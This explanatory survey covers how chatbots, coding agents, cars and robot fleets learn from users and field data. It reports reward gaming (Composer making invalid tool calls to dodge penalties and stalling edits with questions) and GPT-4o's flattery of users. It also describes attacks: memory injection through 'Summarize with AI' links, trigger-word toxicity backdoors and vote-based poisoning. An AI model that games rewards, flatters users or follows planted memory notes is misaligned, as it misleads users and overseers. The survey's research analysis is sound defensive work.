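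PolitiFact reports that Musk had given a different explanation the day after the incident, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please. This would put more of the blame on people who asked leading questions and less on the posts Grok read. The two explanations are compatible, because anyone who brings Grok into an extremist discussion gives it both a question and extremist posts to read. Grok's posts that evening attributed the trouble to "an earlier model iteration", but a chatbot has no special access to the reasons for its output.

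Nobody outside xAI can check how much the users' posts mattered. Blaming old code is more comfortable for a company than blaming its model, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* notes that Musk had promoted an update to Grok only days before. Still, the quick recovery is consistent with xAI's explanation. The company froze Grok's account on X that same evening, although people could still talk to the bot privately, according to Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content*. The company then removed the code and restructured the system surrounding the model.

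While the faulty code was running, it could affect Grok's replies to anyone on X, and everybody could read the results. A SimSimi insult stays in the database until someone deletes it, but xAI stopped the posts from influencing Grok by changing what the bot did with them, without having to delete them.

### Advertisements in an assistant's memory

Many AI assistants now have a memory for each user, with notes such as a preference for formal replies. In 2026 security researchers at Microsoft reported that businesses were trying to add their own notes to these memories. Their websites had a button labelled "Summarize with AI", which opened the visitor's assistant with a request already filled in. The request contained instructions to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source.

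Over 60 days the researchers found more than 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, mostly by examining links in emails. All the companies were real businesses, several in health or finance, and one sold security products. They do not seem to have worked together. The prompts had similar wording because free tools generate the links, and the tools' makers advertise them as a way to get a business into AI memory.

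In this study, Microsoft counted attempts but didn't report how many assistants stored a note or changed a recommendation because of it. It found that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and some tricks that had worked on its own assistant, Copilot, no longer did. Microsoft also sells software that detects these links, so it has some interest in the threat looking serious.

Advertisers' attacks can last longer than trolls' because their aims differ. Trolls want people to notice what they've made a bot say, so the operator finds out quickly, as Microsoft did with Tay. A company that sells accounting software would rather have an assistant recommend its product months later in a normal tone, which gives nobody a reason to post a screenshot. The company also has a financial reason to keep trying long after a troll would have got bored. But advertisers have to name the product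 they want recommended. This allowed Microsoft to count the companies responsible, while most of the people who baited Tay from 4chan remain anonymous.

The harm usually stays with one user because the memory belongs to one account. If a thousand people click the button, it may plant a thousand notes, but none will spread to a colleague's assistant. Each user can also delete the note in the settings, if they think to look there. The consequences can still reach other people. In a hypothetical example from Microsoft, a finance chief clicks such a button on a blog and weeks later commits millions of the firm's money to the supplier that the assistant recommends.

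### What changes when a memory is shared

According to its App Store description, SimSimi now comes in both a shared version, "Everyone's SimSimi", which anybody can teach, and personal versions with one owner each. An advertiser who got a note into a shared memory could reach a thousand users without getting each of them to click on something. Those users could not remove the note themselves and would depend on the operator to find it, but the operator could then fix the problem for everybody with one deletion.

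A shared entry's reach also depends on how often something triggers it. An insult stored under a pupil's name appears only to people who type that name. Similarly, a delivery robot's shared note about a closed gate affects only robots that need that gate. But a note that robots should obey anyone in a yellow jacket could affect them on every street.

*A Safe Collaborative Chatbot for Smart Home Assistants* presents Safebot, a chatbot that learns replies from many users and relies on trustworthy users to identify malicious ones. The researchers were considering letting users choose whether a new reply goes to themselves, their friends or everyone. They also suggest giving children a slightly older version of the chatbot, since replies that have gone longer without complaint are more likely to be safe.

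An older version of the database would protect a child from an insult that other users report within a day, but it would do less against an insult attached to a rarely used name, which might sit there for months before anyone saw it. The researchers also mention how many times people have used a reply without objecting, which is probably a better test than age. Delay has drawbacks for robots too, since a fleet that used last week's shared notes would keep driving to a gate that closed this morning.

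Safebot's developers thought it could go inside a talking toy robot. A working robot could use memory in much the same way, saving a spoken instruction or a description of a past event as text and looking it up before a later task. But neither Safebot nor the chatbot cases show that any robot fleet of 2025 or 2026 shares memories of this kind. The 96 robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience* do pool what they record, but they do so to train a shared policy.

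If a fleet shared spoken instructions as notes, slow retraining would not protect it, because a note could take effect as soon as another robot read it. An attacker would still have to find a robot, which takes more effort than typing at home, but saying a sentence to it takes much less effort than staging a scene for its cameras.

The operator could check whether some of the notes are true, which SimSimi's makers could not do with an insult. When one robot reports a closed gate, the operator can keep the note from the rest of the fleet until the next robot to pass has looked at the gate. A robot can't confirm by looking that it should leave Mrs Patel's parcels behind the shed from now on, so somebody would have to ask her.

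## Chatbots trained on users' ratings and conversations

An operator can delete a false note from a chatbot's memory, but what the chatbot has learned in training is much harder to remove because each conversation or vote slightly changes many of the model's weights. Experiments show that hostile users could exploit such training. But in the clearest failure of a public product, an April 2025 update to ChatGPT, users had only approved of answers they liked.

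### Learning from conversations

*Learning from Dialogue after Deployment* (Hancock, Bordes and colleagues, 2019) describes an early example, a "self-feeding" chatbot from Stanford and Facebook. After each message, the bot estimated how satisfied the user was on a scale from 0 to 1. If the estimate was above 0.5, it saved the preceding conversation, with the user's message as an example of what to say next. Otherwise it asked "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" and saved the answer. The developers periodically retrained the bot on all the examples. They left out the bot's own replies because imitating them would have reinforced its mistakes.

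To learn from such an example, a training program calculates how probable the model considered the user's actual words, then adjusts the weights to make them more probable. For a model that writes one word at a time, training increases the sum

$$\sum_t \log M_\theta(r_t \mid c,\ r_{<t})$$

where $c$ is the conversation so far, $r_t$ is word number $t$ of the user's reply, and $M_\theta$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives that word after the ones before it. The 2019 chatbot ranked ready-made replies instead of writing its own, but training pushed the user's reply up the ranking in a similar way. The new examples made it better at picking out the reply that a person had really given from a list of 20.

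The users in this study were paid crowdworkers with no reason to sabotage the bot. A malicious user could probably have got abuse into the training data by either route. Cheerful insults might have been classed as a satisfied conversation, and angry ones would have made the bot ask what it should have said. Nobody inspected or cleaned the answers to that question. The damage would have been limited, though, because the bot chose all its replies from 127,712 lines that people had written for the original dataset, and abuse could only have changed which line it chose. Facebook's researchers took up the problem of trolls later, with BlenderBot 3.

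Chatbots that compose their own sentences don't have this protection. *A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots* (Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues, 2023) tested two small ones. The researchers built one, DD-BART, from a general language model and about 13,000 everyday dialogues. The other was an early BlenderBot, which Facebook had trained on dialogues chosen to show qualities such as empathy. The researchers generated 24,000 conversations for each bot, with other chatbots playing the users. An automated abuser took part in some conversations. They then retrained each bot on the users' side of a random half of the resulting examples.

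They then sent each retrained bot 1,000 polite and 1,000 abusive messages and measured how many replies were toxic. The table gives the results for whichever of their three ways of generating abuse worked best.

| Conversations containing abuse | DD-BART, polite message | BlenderBot, polite message | DD-BART, abusive message | BlenderBot, abusive message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 0.04% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
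| 1% | 0.12% | 0.20% | 14% | 5% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 2.7% | 38% | 32% |
| 30% | 22% | 7.6% | 61% | 43% |

The bots mostly learned to answer abuse with abuse. *Optimus* (2025), a later paper on defences, cites this work as showing that poisoning 1% of the training data is enough to make a chatbot toxic. That is true if the user is already abusive, but polite users would have got a toxic reply to at most one in 500 messages. The real rates were probably somewhat higher, because the program that judged the replies missed about a third of toxic text when it was tested.

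The researchers also trained the bots to turn abusive only when a message contained a particular word. When a tenth of the training conversations contained abuse, DD-BART gave toxic replies to 75% of polite messages containing the word and 1.3% of those without it. An operator who tested the bot on ordinary messages could easily have missed the problem. BlenderBot resisted this attack unless the planted insults were repetitive, and a duplicate check would catch repetitive insults more easily.

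Filtering out toxic messages before training worked well against attackers who did not try to evade the filter. When 30% of conversations contained abuse, the filter cut the share of DD-BART's replies to abusive messages that were toxic from 61% to 6%. The share was 37% when the simulated attackers reworded their insults to get past such filters.

Weeks and colleagues cite Tay as a real case of this attack, but nobody has established that it was one. Their results suggest how much abuse such an attack on Tay might have taken. To make these bots abusive to polite strangers even one time in thirty, attackers had to get into a tenth of all conversations, which for a popular chatbot would require a large campaign. However, both bots were tiny by current standards, all the users were simulated, and the experiments did not test how soon an operator would have spotted and blocked the abusive accounts.

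### How votes shift a model's preference

Ratings don't give the model new words to imitate. They make it more or less likely to repeat answers it has already given.

Suppose customers of an online shop ask its chatbot whether they can return shoes they have worn. Answer A is "no", which is correct. Answer B is "of course", which is wrong but pleasant to hear. At first the bot gives B 20% of the time. The shop shows both answers to 100 customers and asks which they prefer.

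One common method of training on such choices is direct preference optimization (DPO). For each vote, training reduces the loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\,]\big), \qquad r(y) = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{old}}(y)$ and $\pi_{\text{new}}(y)$ are the probabilities of answer $y$ before and after training, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The setting $\beta$ determines how strongly training holds the model to its old behaviour. If a share $q$ of the voters choose B, the average loss is lowest when

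$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(B)}{\pi_{\text{new}}(A)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(B)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(A)} \times \left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$ and only these two answers to choose from, the votes have the following effect:

| Votes for B out of 100 | Chance that the bot gives B afterwards |
|---|---|
| 25 | 8% |
| 50 | 20% |
| 75 | 43% |
| 90 | 69% |

Votes shift the model from where it started, so an even split changes nothing. With a smaller $\beta$, the same votes have a much larger effect. At $\beta = 0.1$, 75 votes would multiply the odds of B by $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, if training ran to the optimum. In practice, training stops after a limited number of steps, so the number of votes matters as well as the share.

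The formula doesn't include votes on other questions. Even if a million customers have rated the bot's answers about delivery times, someone who casts the only vote on worn shoes has a 100% share. This is a simplification, because all the answers depend on the same weights and training on one question can affect another. Still, as with SimSimi's insults about particular pupils, honest users may give little protection on a subject that few of them care about.

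Many companies first train a separate reward model to predict people's choices. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta does this for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The reward model scores each answer, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted probability that people prefer one answer to the other. If 75 of 100 voters choose answer B over answer A, B's score should be about 1.1 higher, since $\sigma(1.1)$ is roughly 0.75. The company then trains the chatbot to write answers that score well. A few thousand votes can therefore influence the scores of millions of answers that nobody has voted on.

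### What one user can do with votes

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, tested whether one person could plant false information in a model by voting on its answers. Their attacker has an ordinary account and can choose what to ask and how to vote, but can't write the model's answers or touch the training process. Nobody can vote for a falsehood the model never produces, so the attacker sends requests that make the model give either an ordinary answer or the false one, more or less at random, and then approves only the false one.

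The researchers mainly used Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model. In the standard set-up, they trained it on 2,000 ratings, 200 from the attacker and the rest from a public dataset of ordinary feedback. They then asked it to choose between a true and a false statement, using prompts that didn't contain the attacker's special wording.

One test measured how often the model chose the false statement that an invented animal called a wag exists. The attack raised this rate from 5% to 51%, or to 65% if the attacker had also included the question that later users would ask. For false financial news, such as a crash in share prices, the rate rose from 34% to 81%. In the programming test, the rate at which the model chose code that skipped a security check on web connections rose to 53%. The model's score on a general knowledge test hardly changed in any of these cases, so an operator who relied on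 such a test would not have noticed the attack.

Honest feedback also did little to dilute the attack in the financial test. Even when 100 malicious ratings, a number one person could cast in an afternoon, were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues conclude that success depends mainly on the number of malicious ratings and much less on their share. They suspect that the malicious ratings all push the model in one direction, while most honest ratings concern other things and don't counteract them.

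However, a model that knew nothing about a subject would guess the false statement half the time. The 51% for the animal and 53% for the code may therefore mean only that the attack made the model unsure. The 65% and 81% results are harder to explain that way.

The attack on facts and news mostly failed when the researchers asked open questions, such as what a wag is. A model that had truly learned about wags should have mentioned them in its answer. Even with 2,000 malicious ratings out of 5,000, the model went back to its original answers. False claims appeared only when the attacker supplied half of a set of 10,000 ratings, and then in 16% of answers. The attack worked better with insecure code, which the model wrote in 60% of its solutions to open programming tasks after only 200 malicious ratings. The researchers think it is easier to make a model prefer something it already knows how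 to do than to teach it a new fact that contradicts what it knows.

Most of these experiments used a training method that works with single thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. With another method, DPO, the effect on the animal questions was 11% in the forced choice and 5% in open answers. The researchers call this comparable, but it is much weaker than the 51% and 65% with single ratings. They also acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't test. For instance, a company could limit how many of one person's ratings it uses, so an attacker would need more accounts or more people.

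### Ordinary feedback is a poor guide to quality

Most users don't want to corrupt a chatbot, but their reactions can still teach it the wrong lesson. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for feedback in two large collections of real chatbot conversations. They counted as feedback both remarks such as "Great job!" and indirect signs of dissatisfaction, such as rephrasing a request. In the 108 conversations they labelled by hand, more than half of the later user messages contained feedback, nearly all of it negative.

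The rare praise was less useful than it seems. The requests that led to it were slightly more toxic than average, and when the researchers read them, they found that users often praised a model for not refusing an improper request. In one collection, many users praised the model to encourage it to do something harmful. Training a model to repeat whatever earned praise would therefore reward some of the behaviour its operator had tried to prevent.

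Liu and colleagues also trained two models to favour answers that users had praised and avoid those they had complained about. One model improved on a test of short questions. The other scored about the same on that test but did worse on longer, more realistic questions, falling from 26 points to 21 with one of the collections. This may be partly because another language model had to detect the feedback. It correctly labelled messages as praise, complaint or neither only 55% of the time on the fully labelled conversations.

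Users' politeness can also cause errors in training. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) had small language models do simulated shopping tasks by day and trained them each night on the attempts that seemed to have pleased the user. One version of the program that judged users' reactions counted polite resignation as success, and three of the five models trained with it collapsed after learning from failures on the first night. Across 97 two-week runs, models trained on a larger share of failed attempts tended to end up worse (rank correlation −0.81).

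A better judge didn't solve the problem when users couldn't see the result. In a customer service test, the judge read the customers' reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it selected for training were failures. The customers had thanked the model for these because they saw only the conversation and didn't know that the task wasn't done. The users were simulated and the models very small, but the same problem can arise with real users and larger models. For example, a customer who thanks a delivery robot before opening the parcel can't tell its operator whether it brought the right one.

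Random errors in ratings tend to cancel out in a large dataset, but politeness and a liking for obliging answers don't, because they push many people's ratings in the same direction. Deliberate attacks may be even harder for a training method to detect. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) presents a method that learns from the user's next message. It copes well with irrelevant messages but does not by itself distinguish benign messages from hostile ones.

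### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, is the best-known case of a product that became too eager to please. The company released it over 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, admits that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

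The update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says that during training the model repeatedly writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. According to the company, the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

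The ratings probably contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) attributes the problem to the weight given to immediate approval. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI similarly regrets its focus on "short-term feedback". Its fuller account is more cautious. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone but may have contributed to the problem in combination. OpenAI published no experiment that separated their effects.

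There is no sign that anybody coordinated the votes. Each person only had to press the thumbs-up a little more often for a pleasant answer than for a better but less pleasant one. In the shoe example, the 75 customers who prefer "of course" don't need to coordinate either.

OpenAI's automated tests of the update generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide whether to release a model measured flattery. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other results were positive. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

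The trial with real users was especially weak protection because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal it had just added to training. If training makes a model better at winning approval, the model will score higher in a trial that measures approval, whether or not its answers are good.

By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, which reduced much of the harm without retraining. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The Decoder reports that free users got the old version back first and paying users later on Tuesday 29 April. The episode, which lasted five days, shows that infrequent updates do not prevent this kind of failure, since OpenAI had released only five major updates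 to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year.

### Products that retrain within hours

Some companies now update models from user behaviour many times faster than that. The best-documented examples come from Cursor, which makes a program for writing code. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain's *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* describes a model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In September 2025, it took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect the data for the next training step.

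They illustrate the training with a simple reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing scores zero. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when programmers would accept it more than a quarter of the time. Cursor's real formula is more complicated. The retrained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. But acceptance shows only that the programmer wanted the code at that moment. Somebody who accepts insecure code without noticing the flaw rewards it as much as good code.

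By March 2026 the company was using the same approach for Composer, an AI agent that carries out longer programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company could test and release a new version as often as every five hours. At that rate, Tay's sixteen hours online would have allowed three updates. In a trial, Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

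Composer also learned two bad habits without any hostile user. One was to make invalid calls to the programs it uses to read files and run commands. The developers had been discarding every example that contained an invalid call, so the model learned to make such calls on tasks it was likely to fail and thereby avoid a penalty. The developers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. A delivery robot could learn a similar habit if its operators discarded every trip on which it called for help.

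Composer's other, subtler habit was to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. It learned this because part of the reward depended on the quality of its edits. Asking is sensible when a request is unclear, but nothing in the reward made it worthwhile to stop, so the share of replies containing edits began to fall steeply. The team noticed this in its monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to work when real users supply the feedback, because people who are trying to get work done will object. This is partly right, since a programmer soon finds out whether code runs. The argument is weaker when users like the trick, as ChatGPT's users apparently did in April 2025.

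Meta's AI characters show that a slower update cycle can also produce bad habits. Meta released eight new versions between August 2024 and April 2025, roughly one a month, and relied mainly on the preferences of trained annotators because it found users' signals too noisy. In the twelfth version, emoji use rose sharply. The reward model trained on user traffic scored its answers higher than the previous version's 71% of the time, but a measure of how much people used the characters fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had pushed the chatbot beyond the point where the reward model's scores were reliable. They now treat a rate above 65% as a warning.

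A model can be updated often without learning from its users. In February 2026 Elon Musk announced that Grok 4.2 could "learn rapidly" and would improve every week, and he asked for critical feedback, according to the technology site KOCPC. The weekly improvements could come from training on users' conversations, or just from xAI's staff reading the complaints and fixing what they can.

Cursor's posts don't mention anybody trying to corrupt its models. The volume of data offers some protection. At 400 million requests a day, the suggestion model handles about 33 million in two hours, so a saboteur who accepted a thousand bad suggestions in that time would account for one request in 33,000. Honest users' responses would easily outweigh the saboteur's on common programming tasks, but perhaps not on obscure software that hardly anyone else was using during those two hours.

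## How robots and vehicles turn field experience into new behaviour

Programmers help to train Cursor's models just by accepting or rejecting code. People can affect what a car or robot learns without using it, because its cameras record whoever is nearby. Waymo and Tesla collect recordings on public roads all day, but they do a lot of selecting, labelling and testing before they release a new version. Some robot fleets now start learning from a recording within minutes, but in the published trials of those fleets, staff did all the teaching.

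### Waymo: outsiders supply the problem but not the answer

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, says in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that its cars cover millions of miles a week. People couldn't review all of that driving, so a program called the Critic searches the logs for undesirable behaviour, from breaking traffic laws to braking uncomfortably. Waymo also uses feedback from riders and local communities to find events worth examining. A pedestrian can therefore influence which events are examined by complaining about a taxi or by doing something that makes it drive badly.

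According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company generates better responses to the selected events and trains its driving model on those responses. If teenagers keep jumping in front of a taxi to make it brake, they create the situation, but the taxi learns a response generated by Waymo's programs. In the usual account of Tay, by contrast, users supplied the words that the bot learned to say.

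Other programs label the data. Waymo then tests the retrained model in a simulator, where the Critic checks whether the problem has gone. The company releases the new version only after a safety review that combines measurements with expert judgement. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Thirumalai, who wrote Waymo's 2026 post, explains such caution by saying that a physical machine has no refresh button and its makers have to "deal with the consequences".

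Waymo also trains the driving model by reinforcement learning inside the simulator, with rewards and penalties for how it drives. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Showers Us With More Information On Driving Simulation* (2026) quotes the company's count of billions of virtual miles. Outsiders have very little influence on this training, but they have some, because Waymo can turn scenes its cars have recorded into simulated ones.

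The tests may be less independent than they look. Waymo adapts the driving model, the simulator and the Critic from one large model. It wants a good Critic so that the driving model isn't "grading its own homework", but all three could inherit the same weakness from the large model. If that model were bad at recognising people on stilts, the taxi might drive too close to them, the simulator might never produce them and the Critic might not flag the error. Each taxi also has a separate program that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws, which should stop some of these mistakes.

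Waymo's maps can change faster than its driving model. An automated system updates them continuously, so a false road closure, like the closed gate on our delivery robots' shared map, could affect other taxis long before any retraining. But Waymo treats the map as one input among several, and a taxi that reaches the spot can still detect that the road is open. Neither of the company's posts states how often Waymo releases a new version of the driving model.

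### Tesla's drivers have more influence

Owners who use Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software have to watch the road and take over when necessary. Each time they take over, the car can record where the software failed and what the driver did instead. Waymo's riders can complain about the driving, but they don't correct it.

Tesla has far more recordings than it can use. In a talk reported by Teslarati, Ashok Elluswamy, the company's head of AI, said the fleet records the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day. That is about 4.4 million hours, which would take roughly 550,000 people working eight hours a day to watch. Tesla uses automated pipelines to pick out the most valuable samples.

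Tesla looks especially for unusual events. The release notes in Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.6* attribute better handling of odd objects that hang or lean into the car's path to "sourcing infrequent events from the fleet", and better handling of complicated traffic lights to reinforcement learning on hard examples, also from the fleet. Most ordinary driving is therefore unlikely to get into the training data, so hundreds of years of it may dilute the effect of a strange event much less than one would expect.

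The same version prompts drivers who have just taken over to select a reason on the screen. The notes don't explain what Tesla does with the answers. If Tesla uses them as labels, a huge number of drivers are labelling its data without pay, and some will press whatever is quickest. The version also shows owners how far they have gone without taking over. Somebody close to a personal record may put up with a bad lane change, and Tesla would then miss a correction it could have used. Both features are still present in a later release, according to Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.11*.

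Tesla began releasing version 13 of the software in late 2024 and version 14 in October 2025. Electrek's *Tesla releases FSD v14, first major update in a year* reports no significant update in between. But the cars' behaviour can change more often. Tesla Oracle's *FSD v14.3.1 (2026.2.9.7)* lists an upgraded stage of reinforcement learning among the changes in a minor version, and mentions owners who thought some things had got worse. Version 14.3.3 went first to a limited number of early-access owners, according to Tesla Oracle, so these owners are in effect a last round of testers on public roads.

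Tesla can also use what it learns from customers' cars in other machines. With software version 2026.14.6.6, it began using one model for Full Self-Driving, its robotaxis and the feature that brings a parked car to its owner. It is also adapting that model for its humanoid robot, Optimus, according to the page introducing Elluswamy's talk *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026).

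Wayve, a British company, sells driving software to carmakers, including Nissan. Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, an interview with Wayve's head, Alex Kendall, describes the company's bet on one neural network for the whole task of driving, with synthetic data and learned simulators to widen its experience. Passers-by have less influence on synthetic data than on road recordings. But the carmaker can also affect the learning loop, since it presumably has a say in what its cars record and when customers get an update.

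Outsiders can affect some steps of Waymo's and Tesla's loops much more than others:

| Step | What the companies do | Outsiders who can affect it |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Cars record ordinary driving | Anyone on the street; Tesla's drivers |
| Selection | Programs pick out poor driving and rare events | People who complain to Waymo; Tesla drivers who take over; passers-by who do something unusual |
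| Labelling | Waymo's programs label events and generate better responses; Tesla asks drivers why they took over | Tesla's drivers, if the company trains on their answers |
| Training | Staff retrain the model | Nobody directly |
| Testing | Waymo runs simulations and a safety review; Tesla also has a learned simulator | Passers-by, if a recorded scene becomes a simulated one |
| Release | Waymo waits for the safety review; Tesla starts with a few owners | Early-access owners, who report problems |

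### SOP: copying corrections within seconds

The Chinese robot maker AgiBot has taken part in three projects that shorten this loop to minutes. In all three, the policy is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction such as "Pack the phone" and produces movements. Each robot uploads a recording after each attempt at a task, and a central computer continuously trains the shared policy on the recordings.

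*SOP* (January 2026) tested ten two-armed robots for three hours at a time. Four restocked groceries, three folded laundry and three assembled cardboard boxes. In the main version, a person takes control when a robot is about to fail, and the policy learns to copy the correction. Another version learns from rewards as well as interventions. A central computer publishes new weights every 25 training steps, and they typically reach the robots within seconds to tens of seconds. The robots load them between attempts so the policy doesn't change halfway through a movement.

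The training data mixes new recordings with older demonstrations by people. Each task counts equally, and within a task the share of new data is

$$\omega = \frac{e^{\alpha \ell_{\text{new}}}}{e^{\alpha \ell_{\text{new}}} + e^{\ell_{\text{old}}}}$$

where $\ell_{\text{new}}$ and $\ell_{\text{old}}$ are the policy's average recent errors on new and old data, and $\alpha$ is a setting above 1 that favours new data. The researchers keep the share between 20% and 80%. With $\alpha = 1.5$, for example, and an error of 0.5 on both kinds of data, new recordings make up 56% of the mix. If the error on new data doubles, their share rises to 73%.

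This makes sense when a robot meets an unfamiliar shelf and needs to learn about it quickly. But the policy would also predict malicious corrections badly, at least at first, and the formula would then use more of the new data. The 80% limit means at least a fifth of the examples still come from the old demonstrations.

After three hours, the robots succeeded in 94% of 200 grocery attempts, 96% of 50 laundry attempts and 98% of 50 box attempts. The grocery tests used a fixed set of 40 objects, and a typical training session had already included about 70% of them, so the grocery result is weaker evidence of how the robots would handle new goods.

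A small amount of correction can change a policy a lot. In a model with half the usual preparatory training, another 80 hours of demonstrations raised success from 57.6% to 61.2%. Three hours with SOP raised it from 57.1% to 80%. The corrections were so effective because they addressed mistakes the current policy was making. Using more robots also sped up learning. On the grocery tasks, one robot needed 174 minutes to reach 80% success, while four needed 72.

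New robots can join the fleet by connecting to the system's message queue, and the central computer then finds and uses their data automatically. The researchers present this as a way to grow to hundreds of robots without reconfiguring anything. A company using the system outside a laboratory would also need to verify that whatever connects is one of its robots.

### Learning While Deploying: judging moves by how attempts end

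In *Learning while Deploying*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) used 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks. Four involved restocking groceries. The other four were brewing tea, making fruit juice, mixing cocktails and packing shoes, and each usually took three to five minutes. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it didn't. People could still intervene, and their movements went into the data alongside the robots' own, with the same reward at the end.

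One score after four minutes doesn't show which movements helped. The researchers therefore train a second model to estimate how promising each movement is. During the trial, its target for a movement is

$$y = r + \gamma^{H}\,\mathrm{Quant}_\tau\big(V(s')\big)$$

Here $r$ is any reward earned during the movement, $s'$ is the situation afterwards, and $V(s')$ is the spread of estimates for the movements on record in that situation. The factor $\gamma^{H}$ slightly discounts later rewards. $\mathrm{Quant}_\tau$ picks a point in the spread, which at $\tau = 0.9$ is the lowest value that at least 90% of the estimates don't exceed.

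This is deliberately optimistic. Suppose the records contain ten ways to continue after the robot has picked up the teapot, and the model assigns 0.3 to eight of them and 0.9 to the other two. The average is 0.42, but the target uses 0.9. Wang and colleagues want to preserve rare successes that the robots could repeat, and they lower $\tau$ when the estimates are very uncertain. The method cannot by itself tell a rare success from a failure wrongly labelled a success, so a few false labels could make a bad movement look promising.

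There is a limit on how far such an error should push the policy. The researchers aim for the distribution

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed policy trained on human demonstrations, $Q$ is the estimated value of movement $a$ in situation $s$, and $\lambda$ is 2. If $Q$ runs from 0 to 1, the best possible rating multiplies the odds of one movement over another by at most $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65. Small changes can add up over the hundreds of movements in a pot of tea, and real training won't match the formula exactly. But as long as the reference policy stays fixed, the target doesn't drift further away with every update.

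About half of the training examples come from old data and half from the current trial. The old data totals 652.5 hours. About half of it is demonstrations, and the rest is earlier attempts by robots and sessions in which people deliberately explored ways to fail. A four-hour trial adds about 60 robot-hours, so even at the end of the trial, an hour of new experience appears in training about eleven times as often as an hour of old experience.

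In an eight-hour run with 16 robots, finished attempts took a median of 41 seconds to become available for training, and new weights took a median of 38 seconds to reach a robot. Training adds to this time, and a single attempt has only a small effect, but that effect could begin to reach the whole fleet within minutes.

The average score over the eight tasks rose from 0.76 for a policy trained only on demonstrations to 0.95. For groceries the score is a success rate, but for the long tasks trained evaluators gave each step 1, 0.5 or 0, so the average doesn't mean that the robots succeeded 95% of the time. The tea score of 0.89, for example, could include many pots with one botched step. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that their method does not explicitly take safety into account.

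### Collective Experience Learning: copying the fleet's successes

By October 2026, robots could improve without new human corrections. In Collective Experience Learning, the method in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, operators only label each attempt a success or failure and reset the scene, though the starting policy had already learned from human demonstrations and interventions. Cloud servers run the policy and send each robot its movements, so only the servers need to load new weights.

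The policy copies movements only from successful attempts. When a robot fails, a program takes up to three seconds of its recording from just before the end and finds the ten most similar stretches in the successful recordings. Training then uses those stretches more often. If a robot drops a charger, for example, the policy trains more on recordings of robots that were in a similar position and held on to it.

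Each short sequence of movements $i$ has a priority $w_i$, which changes after every search:

$$w_i \leftarrow 0.88\,w_i + \text{overlap}_i$$

The overlap adds up how much of the sequence lies within the stretches the search has just found. A sequence wholly within one of them gains 1, and about 0.28 of that gain is left after ten more searches that don't find it. In a trial with 16 robots packing phones, switching off this search reduced the success rate from 86.7% to 64.2%.

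During this stage, training uses only the rolling window of the fleet's own successes. The old demonstrations can influence the result only through the starting policy. If false successes filled the window, there would be no trusted recordings to counteract them, although the false ones would eventually drop out of the window.

The largest trial used 96 robots to put a phone and its accessories into a box. Failures fell from 25 in 120 attempts to two, raising the success rate from 79.2% to 98.3%. People controlling the robots remotely succeeded 75% of the time. The tests used two robots that had collected no training data, with 60 attempts on each, so the improvement didn't depend on the quirks of particular machines. However, all the robots were the same model, and the training data came from one site.

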